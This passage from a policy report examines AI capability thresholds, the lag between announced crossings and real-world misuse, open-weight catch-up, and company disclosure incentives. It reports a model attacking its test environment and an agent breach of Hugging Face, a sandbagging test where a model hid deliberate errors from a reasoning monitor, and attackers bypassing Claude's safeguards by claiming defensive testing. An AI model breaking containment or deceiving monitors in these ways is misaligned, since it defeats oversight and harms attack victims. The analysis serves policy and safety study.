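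A capability rating also does not measure what a model is inclined to do. After the breach, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attacked them in 56% of the tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. If these results hold outside the test, Astra is less likely to break out by itself, despite its higher rating. However, Astra may have recognised that it was being tested, and a criminal could still try to misuse it.

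The evidence points mainly to a failure of containment, made worse by a policy that required too little protection below Critical. Sol's rating was justified. The prototype is the main worry for anyone who relies on published crossings, because a company can have a very dangerous model for months without telling the public that it exists.

### Why a cyber claim can be checked sooner than a biological one

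Software can usually check whether an attack has worked. In ExploitGym, for example, a model succeeds only if it takes control of the target and retrieves a piece of data that the test has just generated. A second check looks for shortcuts. In many biology studies, by contrast, graders have to judge whether a written plan would work in practice.

The tests are also quick to run. Astra's two attacks on the browser took 41 hours in total, whereas the Active Site laboratory trial of novices took more than a year to prepare and run. Testers can collect newly disclosed software flaws every few months, which keeps the answers out of a model's training data. Because the model does the hacking itself, testers don't need hundreds of volunteers to test its ability.

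In Astra's system card, OpenAI concludes that the model meets the Critical definition for cybersecurity, but it still treats Astra as High for biology only as a precaution, more than a year after it first did so with ChatGPT agent. Astra passed the indicative score on three of the four biology tests for that level, but OpenAI thinks two of the three may have become too easy. On one of them, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and passed only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI adds that laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

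Some parts of a cyber threshold are nearly as hard to check as a biological one. OpenAI's worst scenarios include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a break-in at financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. Nobody can responsibly test a model on a working power grid or payment system. The alternative is to use simulations, but the public ones so far have not included defenders.

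The tests also give little evidence of how much a model helps a person. OpenAI's experts withheld their own ideas from Astra because the threshold concerns what a model can do alone. A skilled attacker would direct the model towards promising weaknesses and stop it from wasting time, so the results are probably a lower limit on what the two could do together. A beginner might get much less out of the model. Measuring how much the model helps either of them would require the kind of trial with human participants that makes testing slow in biology.

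Negative findings may become less reliable as models improve. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, a program reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Because OpenAI instructed the models to underperform, the test doesn't show whether Astra would do so by itself, but OpenAI concedes that it probably wouldn't catch the model reliably if it tried. A model's failure to produce a working exploit is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, though a success still proves ability.

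Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports an argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weak evidence about what either model can do, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their models' strongest hacking abilities, and an attacker who gets past the restrictions still needs a target and a reason to attack it.

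## How much time passes between a published crossing and real misuse

A warning helps defenders only if it reaches them before the attack. Measuring the notice a crossing gives requires a date for the warning and a date for the harm, and there are several candidates for each.

| Date | What happens | How well outsiders can date it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability present | A model inside a company first has the ability | Poorly, and the company itself may not know until its next tests |
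| Crossing published | The company announces that the model is at the threshold | To the day |
| Model released | Customers can use the model | To the day |
| Open-weight match | Anyone can download a model with the same ability | Roughly, from test scores |
| First misuse | Someone uses the ability in an attack | Only after someone detects the attack and reports it |
| First severe harm | An attack does damage on the scale that the threshold is meant to prevent | Probably well, although the model's part in it may stay unclear |

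Lead time is the time from the publication of the crossing to the first misuse. The time from the capability's first appearance to publication is how long the public was unaware of it. The time from publication until an open-weight model matches the capability is how long a company's safeguards can limit who has it. The time from publication to the first severe harm is usually what people understand by "warning", and it could be years longer than the lead time.

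An attack ends the lead time only if it matches the threshold's definition. OpenAI's High level in biology, for example, covers help to novices, so an attack by a trained virologist who used a chatbot to tidy notes would not count. Breaches by a company's own agents during testing, such as July's attack on Hugging Face, don't count either, because they are accidents rather than misuse.

### The record in cybersecurity

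Much of the public evidence of misuse comes from Anthropic's reports on how people abuse Claude, but Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The last column of this table therefore counts from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI first gave a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, a High designation in cybersecurity.

| Date | Event | Days from OpenAI's first High designation |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2025 | Anthropic reports large-scale extortion carried out with Claude | 162 before |
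| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign GTG-1002 | About 143 before |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic discloses GTG-1002 | 84 before |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 0 |
| Spring 2026 | An attacker uses Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a system for building websites | About 24 to 115 after, if spring means March to May |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI states that Astra is at the Critical level | 208 after |
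| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic reports on misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | 217 after |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes an extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The ransomware seller had clearly overcome a lack of skill, but writing malicious software is only one part of an attack, and OpenAI's High level requires a model to automate whole operations or the search for important security flaws.

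The GTG-1002 case comes closer. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers, whom Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm.

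The attackers in GTG-1002 were already automating most of an espionage campaign about 143 days before any company announced a model at OpenAI's High level. If that campaign counts as misuse at the High level, the lead time was negative.

A good objection to this calculation is that it compares one company's model with another company's threshold. OpenAI's designation applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and isn't evidence of when Claude reached a similar level. The campaign also doesn't clearly meet OpenAI's definition, because people still did 10 to 20% of the work. The February designation was precautionary, so even GPT-5.3-Codex may not have had the ability.

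The objection holds on one point: GTG-1002 does not show that OpenAI gave its warning late. But which company's model the attackers used matters less to the public, because attackers can choose whichever model suits them. Someone who waited for the first High designation before worrying about automated hacking would have started worrying after it had already happened. The negative figure is best read as a gap in the whole system's coverage, since the company whose model the attackers used had no threshold that could have produced a warning.

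Anthropic did warn the public in another way shortly before it disclosed the campaign. It argued that cybersecurity had reached an inflection point and that models were now useful for real operations, based partly on evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. The warning described a general trend and named no threshold, but readers could learn more from it about what attackers could do with Claude than from the absence of an announced crossing.

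### Which later cases match the threshold

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes several more candidates. It was published on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Most of the cyber operations in the report used AI to carry out or coordinate the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

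In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist used Claude to develop and debug an attack that exploited a previously undocumented WordPress flaw to create an administrator account without a valid password. The attack worked on at least four websites. Separately, the activist's agents took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform. If this is the first case that fully matches the High level, the lead time was somewhere between three and a half and sixteen weeks.

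Other cases fit the definition at least as well but are harder to date. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective, known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and used it to reach about 200 of its customers. They also copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic gives no start date for the operation. If it began in December or January, the lead time would be negative even if GTG-1002 were excluded.

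A group in Changsha, China, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, went furthest in looking for new flaws. Two of its members were undergraduates. The group's agents took apart the software of network and security products, proposed possible vulnerabilities, wrote attacks and tested them on copies in a laboratory. They kept working while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month that were previously unknown. The group targeted about 50 organisations. In a separate workflow, it tried to exploit the same kinds of product at several government bodies.

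That resembles part of OpenAI's Critical definition, except that a Critical model needs no human help. The case probably shouldn't count as Critical-level misuse, because many of the findings were only "possible" flaws, people designed the workflows and chose the products, and the successful break-ins Anthropic describes relied partly on weak or stolen passwords. If it did count, the lead time at that level would be negative too, because Anthropic disrupted the group by August, before OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

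The main source for these cases is Anthropic, which sells access to the model involved. Outsiders have confirmed part of its account in one case. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage operation that stole data through hotel wireless networks and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software recognised it. Microsoft had published its own report in July on the same method of theft and delivery. That report supports the claim that the attacks happened, but Microsoft could not observe how much of the work Claude had done.

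Judging uplift also requires estimating what the attackers could have done alone. Investigators used to infer an attacker's resources from the sophistication of the attack, but a polished attack could now come from a state or from a student with a model's help. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of Claude-aided attacks into a standard catalogue of techniques and found patterns that cast doubt on sophistication as a measure of how dangerous an attacker is.

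### From first misuse to severe harm

None of these operations came near the severe harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. Losses that OpenAI counts as severe start at $100 billion. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause that much damage. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far.

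If the bar for severe harm is lower, the first case could come much sooner. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, figures they took from laws on frontier AI. An attack that caused $2 billion in damage would meet their definition but fall far short of OpenAI's. Anyone who claims that a crossing gave a certain number of months' warning of "severe harm" therefore has to say which definition they are using.

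### Biology, where the lead time is still running

In biology, the count starts with Anthropic's designation of Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Stephen Casper, a co-author of the Belfer Center study, there had been no major biological or chemical attack with AI's help by October 2026. There have been lesser cases, but none clearly matches Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold.

Anthropic's September report describes five biological research efforts that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic believes no company had previously published evidence of this kind from its own platform. It doesn't claim that any of the researchers meant harm.

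| Research | What happened with Claude | Why it does not end the lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the chikungunya virus so that it spreads better and evades immunity | Anthropic's filter blocked the grant application in May 2026, but Claude later helped edit research papers | The users were virologists |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models | The help was mostly clerical, and the user was a researcher |
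| Immune evasion in the family of viruses that includes smallpox | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | The plan was to weaken the virus, at an established laboratory |
| Designing molecules from animal venoms | Claude helped build a catalogue and a design program | The stated aim was new medicines, and the user was a researcher |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Claude helped write progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague | The stated aims were largely medical, and the user was a researcher |

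All five cases involve working scientists, whereas the lower thresholds describe amateurs. Opus 5's grant application comes closest to CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because it included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the doses. But a research plan is still far from a weapon, and Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

Two cases from India are easy to confuse. In the Harvard interview, Casper mentions an attack there in which people consulted models about compounds such as ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and appears to mean the bombing near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026) reports that, according to the charge sheet, one of the accused learned about bomb designs, rockets and explosive mixtures from YouTube and ChatGPT. The biology thresholds don't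 cover conventional explosives like these.

The other case does involve ricin. IDSA's *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India*, from an Indian defence institute, describes the arrest on 8 November 2025 of a doctor with nearly four kilograms of castor-bean mash. The arrest came about six months after Anthropic's designation. Possession of the mash doesn't show that a model helped, but if a court found that one had given the doctor significant help, this would be the closest match so far. Even then, a foiled ricin plot might not have the "serious potential for catastrophic damages" that CB-1 requires.

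The biology lead time is therefore incomplete. It was about 16 months in October 2026 and will keep growing until a matching case occurs. Statisticians call such a measurement censored, and leaving it out of an average makes the result much too low. Suppose there had been five unrelated crossings. Misuse followed two of them, after two and four months, and had not followed the other three after 16 months. The average of the two completed cases is three months. Even if misuse followed the other three tomorrow, the average of all five would be almost 11 months. Assuming a constant risk, the best estimate is the total time observed divided by the number of misuses, which is 54 months divided by two, or 27 months.

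In biology there are no finished cases at all, so the data can only set a limit. If misuse arrives at a constant rate of h per month, the chance of seeing none in T months is:

chance of no misuse = exp(−h·T)

With T = 16, this chance is below 5% only if h is above about 0.19, meaning an average wait of less than about five months. Sixteen months without an attack therefore make a very short lead time unlikely, but they are consistent with an average wait of six months or ten years, or with an attack never happening. Counting every new CB-1 model separately wouldn't help much, because the designations concern nearly the same ability and a single attack could end several waits at once.

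Attacks with such weapons were rare before language models existed. The best-known American case is still the anthrax letters of October 2001, mentioned in the Combating Terrorism Center's history of terrorist interest in weapons of mass destruction. Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. If that continues, the capability could exist for years before anyone tried to use it, because attackers chose other methods.

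Harm may also come first from abilities that have no threshold. A researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram reports in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs deadlier and to study failed attacks. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as biological, chemical and nuclear ones. If an ability has no threshold, no crossing can be published, so there is no lead time to measure.

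### Open-weight models as a second clock

A company can filter requests to its own model and ban suspicious users. But it can no longer control who has a dangerous ability once someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability, because anyone can run that model privately. Researchers can estimate the time between a published crossing and such a release even if nobody ever carries out an attack.

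Two recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are fairly close. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

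The estimates differ on the direction of change. AISI's estimate of the gap has narrowed, while Epoch AI had earlier put the general lag at three months. They may differ because they measure different things, and an open model can catch up faster in hacking than in other skills. AISI's latest range is also based on only two models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

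Adding these lags to the dates of OpenAI's two cyber crossings gives a rough timetable.

| Assumed lag | Match for GPT-5.3-Codex (High, 5 February 2026) | Match for Astra (Critical, 1 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| 7 months | 5 September 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| 10 months, the longest gap AISI measured for most of 2025 | 5 December 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

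These dates are illustrations, because the lags are averages or ranges for particular models and the next open model could arrive early or late. The timetable also depends on the original announcement, which was itself uncertain, so an open model that matched GPT-5.3-Codex on every test might still lack the ability that High describes.

Once a model's weights are public, users can train it further to remove its refusals or strengthen its harmful abilities. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper estimates that this costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars. Users can also download one of about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that others have already altered.

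Access can also spread before an open model catches up. Thieves steal the digital keys that paying customers use to access Claude, then use or sell them. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to get into an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic also accuses Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. It counts 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026. Anthropic found in its own research that a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities even when few of the answers concerned biology or hacking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this copying, but the copying would help explain why the lag is short.

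### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she responds to people who hope to keep dangerous AI away from bad actors for good. She considers it more realistic, and less authoritarian, to use the buffer to make society harder to hurt.

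*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting who develops or obtains AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. As well as limiting access, it proposes reducing the damage that a capability does at a given level of spread.

For both arguments, a crossing is most useful because it can mark the start of the buffer. On the timetable above, if the lag was four to seven months, defenders had between 120 and 212 days from OpenAI's High designation until an open-weight model matched that capability. That holds even though GTG-1002 makes the lead time negative. A company that had ignored the 2025 attacks could still have spent the spring of 2026 replacing old software, before anyone could run a comparable model without supervision.

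The usefulness of a buffer depends on how quickly people can build defences. Four months is long enough to install most software updates, although hospitals and power companies often take longer with equipment they can't easily switch off. Work in biology is much slower. If the four-month lag also holds there, an open-weight model could match the capability that raised the alarm before a laboratory trial like Active Site's had shown whether the alarm was correct. According to The Decoder, AISI has warned that the shrinking gap already leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare.

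### How a major attack might come about

The Belfer Center study is a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine a disaster has happened and work backwards to its likely causes. Casper told Harvard Gazette that the researchers expect a large AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Attackers would trick a closed model into giving help it is supposed to refuse, while they could use an open-weight model as it is, retrain it or download an altered copy.

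The study's reasoning about closed models depends on using several safeguards together. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, check inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep asking about dangerous subjects. Casper thinks these measures work well together, though not perfectly. The company with the weakest safeguards therefore matters more than the one that publishes the most warnings.

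Anthropic's chikungunya case shows how that could happen. The virologists were using a reseller's platform. After Anthropic's filter blocked their requests, the platform's developer routed refused questions to a competitor's model and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. A crossing that leads one company to strengthen its filters can therefore move the risk elsewhere without reducing it much.

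Casper expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, and thinks attackers may not need much more to strike important infrastructure with large groups of agents. Casper is vaguer in the interview about when a major attack might happen, seeing credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now" and stressing how hard it is to predict when a particular capability will arrive. The uncertainty is even greater in biology and chemistry, because researchers publish less.

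### Misuse that comes to light late, or never happens

The recorded date of the first misuse is the date of the first case that anyone has found. Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 about two months after noticing the operation. Its September 2026 report covers operations it had disrupted up to nine months earlier. Boko Haram has used AI since 2023, but this became known at least two years later, and only because a researcher went to Nigeria and interviewed people in the summer of 2025 and early 2026.

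Each such delay makes the lead time look longer than it is. It also lowers the minimum average wait that can be inferred from the 16 months without a publicly known biological plot. If such plots typically took six months to become public, only the first 10 of those months would count as observed, and the shortest plausible average wait would drop from about five months to a little over three. Detection will probably get worse as open-weight models improve, because nobody reviews the conversations of someone who runs a model at home.

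If a company announces a crossing and then adds safeguards, those safeguards may prevent the very attack that would have confirmed the warning. Anyone who later reviews the record will find no misuse after the announcement and will have difficulty telling the warning from a false alarm.

A year without a visible attack is weak evidence that a dangerous capability isn't real. Suppose that a real capability without safeguards would lead to a visible attack within a year 10% of the time, and that safeguards prevent four out of five such attacks, lowering the chance to 2%. A reader who was 50% sure that the capability was real should lower that to 47.4% after a year without an attack if there were no safeguards, and to 49.5% if there were.

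Blocked attempts are a better source of evidence. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters kept the researcher's most dangerous work off its stronger models, so the researcher did it with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. This shows that there was demand for the capability and that a safeguard changed what help the researcher could get. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, while it caught many attackers using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Safeguards may explain the difference, but it could also be that fewer people have access to Mythos or that Anthropic missed some attacks.

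A fairer test would compare models of similar ability with different safeguards. If attackers use an open-weight model for something they tried and failed to do with a closed one, the closed model's safeguards were preventing real harm, and the crossing that prompted them was not a false alarm. For this comparison, companies would have to publish how many serious attempts they block on each model, how many people use it, and how long each attempt took to detect.

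## Company disclosures as forecasts: advance notices, gaps and incentives

Companies sometimes announce that a threshold crossing is coming before they declare it, which gives defenders more time than if they learned of the crossing when a new model was released. OpenAI and Anthropic issued at least five advance notices between February 2025 and August 2026, and a crossing followed each one within about five months.

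| Notice | What the company announced | Crossing that followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, February 2025 | Its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats | ChatGPT agent treated as High, July 2025 | About 5 months |
| Anthropic, CBRN weapons, February 2025 | Its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards | Claude Opus 4 released under ASL-3 as a precaution, May 2025 | About 3 months |
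| OpenAI, biology, June 2025 | Its models were approaching the High level, and it was strengthening its safeguards | ChatGPT agent, as above | About 1 month |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, December 2025 | It was planning as if each new model could reach High | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, February 2026 | About 2 months |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | It could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level | Astra judged to be Critical, 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

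The median interval is about two months. In cybersecurity, the December notice came about three months after Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so the lead time is negative even when counted from the notice. The notice was more useful to organisations preparing for open-weight models. One that began replacing old software in December 2025 had about two months more than one that waited for OpenAI's designation in February.

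### How much the notices predict

Five correct notices out of five is a short record. A company whose notices failed 45% of the time would still get five right in a row about one time in 20. Two of the five also concerned the same crossing. If those two count as one success, the failure rate could be as high as 53% by the same standard.

The list may also omit notices that were not followed by a crossing. These are harder to find because no later event prompts anyone to look for them. A fair count would need every advance notice the companies gave, including those in system cards that few people read.

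Some statements are also too vague to judge as right or wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its framework that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could soon create a meaningful risk of severe harm. It named no model, date or threshold, so almost any later crossing could make the statement look right.

Anthropic's June 2026 comment that its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 was much less clear than earlier ones also reads like a hint that a crossing was near. In September, however, the company judged that Opus 5.5 was still below CB-2. This isn't a false alarm, because Anthropic had not predicted a crossing.

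A larger problem is that the company giving the notice also decides whether it comes true. Three of the four crossings in the table were precautionary designations. Anthropic had decided on stronger safeguards before it had test results for Opus 4, so its notice was partly a statement of its own plans and could have come true regardless of what the model could do.

The August 2026 notice about Astra was a better test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its assessment preliminary and had not yet classified the model. OpenAI could still have concluded that Astra was only at the High level, and its definition of Critical was the same on 1 September as on 7 August. But OpenAI already had the model and its first results when it gave the notice, so the notice was closer to a provisional finding than a forecast.

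Even a notice that mostly reports a company's plans can be useful. In its June 2025 biology notice, OpenAI described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing, so outsiders knew what to expect before the July designation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI also voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay Astra's release.

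Companies could make their notices much easier to score by attaching a probability and a deadline. A company might give a 70% chance that it will designate a model as High in biology by the end of September, under the current definition, and separately estimate the chance that the model has the capability. Of ten notices given at 70%, about seven should come true. Checking the capability estimate would still require outside evidence, because the company's own designation cannot confirm it.

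### What a company knows before it gives notice

In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its own safety standards. Because staff test and use such models before any release, the company may find a dangerous capability well before it tells the public.

Sometimes a company doesn't know what its own model can do. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI couldn't have warned the public about an ability it didn't expect its model to have. Faster disclosure would help only with capabilities that a company has already noticed.

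The quality of a notice also depends on the staff who produce it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI changed who was responsible for this work weeks before its most serious designation, and outsiders had no way to check whether the change affected the tests.

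### When the thresholds themselves change

A forecast that a model will reach a threshold is hard to judge if the threshold changes before the deadline. Both companies have made major changes since they began giving notices.

In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and dropped the Low and Medium ratings, leaving only High and Critical. The lower ratings had given readers some idea of a model's progress towards High. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. An OpenAI model could now become far more persuasive without crossing any threshold that the company could announce.

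The revised framework tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. Slow damage to public debate would probably not meet the last criterion. These criteria may be a reasonable way to choose where to focus strict safeguards, but they exclude a risk that many people would want to hear about.

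OpenAI also split up its Model Autonomy category. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked risk and moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics, which have no High or Critical levels. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's agents did something very similar at Hugging Face in July 2026. The cyber thresholds cover part of that ability, but OpenAI had no separate threshold for long-range autonomy.

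Readers can miss these changes. In August 2026, 16 months after the revision, Help Net Security still listed harmful persuasion among the risks the framework covers. If a specialist publication can describe an old version by mistake, someone who reads only a headline about a crossed threshold is unlikely to know which definition applies.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped the company's promise to pause, so news that a Claude model had crossed an upper threshold no longer means that training has to stop. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections.

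OpenAI announced the next revision of its framework on 18 August 2026, between its first notice about Astra and the designation. According to Constantin, the company had concluded that the existing framework, written mostly in December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach covering both training and deployment. By November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

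The July breach showed that the old framework needed revision because it had left dangerous internal tests without enough protection. But if a developer can change a definition just as its models approach it, outsiders can't tell whether the risk has changed or only the wording. Developers could address this by reporting each new model's results under both the old and new definitions for a year. This would take extra work, but it would let forecasters settle questions they had asked before the change.

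### Reasons to understate a capability

The main reason for a company to understate a capability is that a higher designation brings expense and delays. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI described "great cost and delays" from tightening security in its research environments. It paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Some of these expenses and delays followed the Hugging Face breach and would have arisen without the Astra finding.

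Competition adds to the pressure. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that OpenAI might adjust the framework's requirements if a rival released a high-risk model. It also covered reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, defended the company's approach, saying automation had achieved "a good balance". Shorter reviews leave less time to discover an ability that would delay a release, though they don't prove that anyone hid a result.

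Lawsuits could discourage disclosure too. Asianet Newsable reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. A dated public notice could help prove that a company knew about a danger, but silence could support a claim that it misled people. A lawyer trying to avoid both risks might favour a phrase such as "cannot rule out" to acknowledge that a model may have a dangerous ability without conceding that it does.

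Companies that sell shares to the public must also comply with securities law. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic may be unable to publish certain measurements until 14 December 2026, when the quiet period after its share offering ends. If it published an important figure that it had left out of its prospectus, investors might sue over the omission. Mowshowitz considers this a plausible explanation for Anthropic's silence but has no direct evidence for it.

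### Reasons to overstate a capability

A warning can also serve as advertising for a product. In its notice of 7 August, OpenAI reported major advances in agentic coding in the same sentence as the advances in cybersecurity. Customers who want a strong coding model, or help finding flaws in their own software, could see that as a good reason to wait for Astra.

There is little evidence that investors reward companies for announcing dangerous capabilities. Asianet Newsable quotes a trader who praised Anthropic's ability to solve famous mathematical problems, and reports that the company's shares rose 17% in one day around the time of its stock market debut. Neither detail shows that such announcements raise a company's value, because the trader was praising mathematical ability and newly listed shares can jump for many reasons.

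A company might also overstate a danger to persuade governments or rivals to accept common rules. According to Infocom, OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies keep developing stronger models without putting the most careful companies at a disadvantage. The argument may be right, but OpenAI would gain commercially from shared standards if it already pays for stricter safeguards than its competitors.

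Companies are probably more likely to overstate a model's capabilities when the resulting designation would burden them little, and to understate them when it would burden them heavily. Once a company has built filters for the lower biology threshold, applying them to another model takes relatively little work, and a precautionary designation protects it from accusations that it ignored a danger. An upper threshold can delay a major release or require an entirely new standard of protection. These incentives should make false alarms more common at the lower thresholds (High and CB-1) and misses more common at the upper ones (Critical and CB-2).

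Anthropic handled its doubts about Opus 4 differently from its doubts about Mythos 5, which fits this pattern. OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical goes against the pattern and deserves extra credit because the admission was against the company's interests. However, OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It had already accepted much of the delay by then, so the designation hurt its interests less than it would have on 7 August.

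### What the law adds

California, New York and the European Union now require large AI developers to disclose some of this information, but much of it goes to officials and not to the public.

| Rules | What the public receives | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework, including how it sets and assesses thresholds. Major changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. A report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. | Summaries of the risks from models in internal use, normally every three months. Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. |
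| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A framework and model reports similar to California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these are needed to address the risk | Notice within two weeks after a model meets a computing threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Under the code, a full model report by the time the model goes on the market, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. |

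The European notice could come earliest, because a developer may know during training that a model will exceed the computing threshold. But the amount of computing doesn't show whether the model can help someone make a weapon. California's quarterly summaries are closer to a capability warning and cover unreleased models, but they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. None of the three sets of rules requires a company to tell the public as soon as it concludes that an unreleased model has reached a threshold.

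The law also defines danger differently from the companies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The document warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

California law counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Belfer Center researchers adopted the same level, which is far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm. A model may therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law, and a legal report may mention that risk, even if the model has crossed none of OpenAI's thresholds.

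California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives them a reason to avoid overstating the risk as well as understating it. But a court would find it much easier to judge whether a company misreported a test score than whether it was right to call a model's help to novices "meaningful".

### What outside auditors could check

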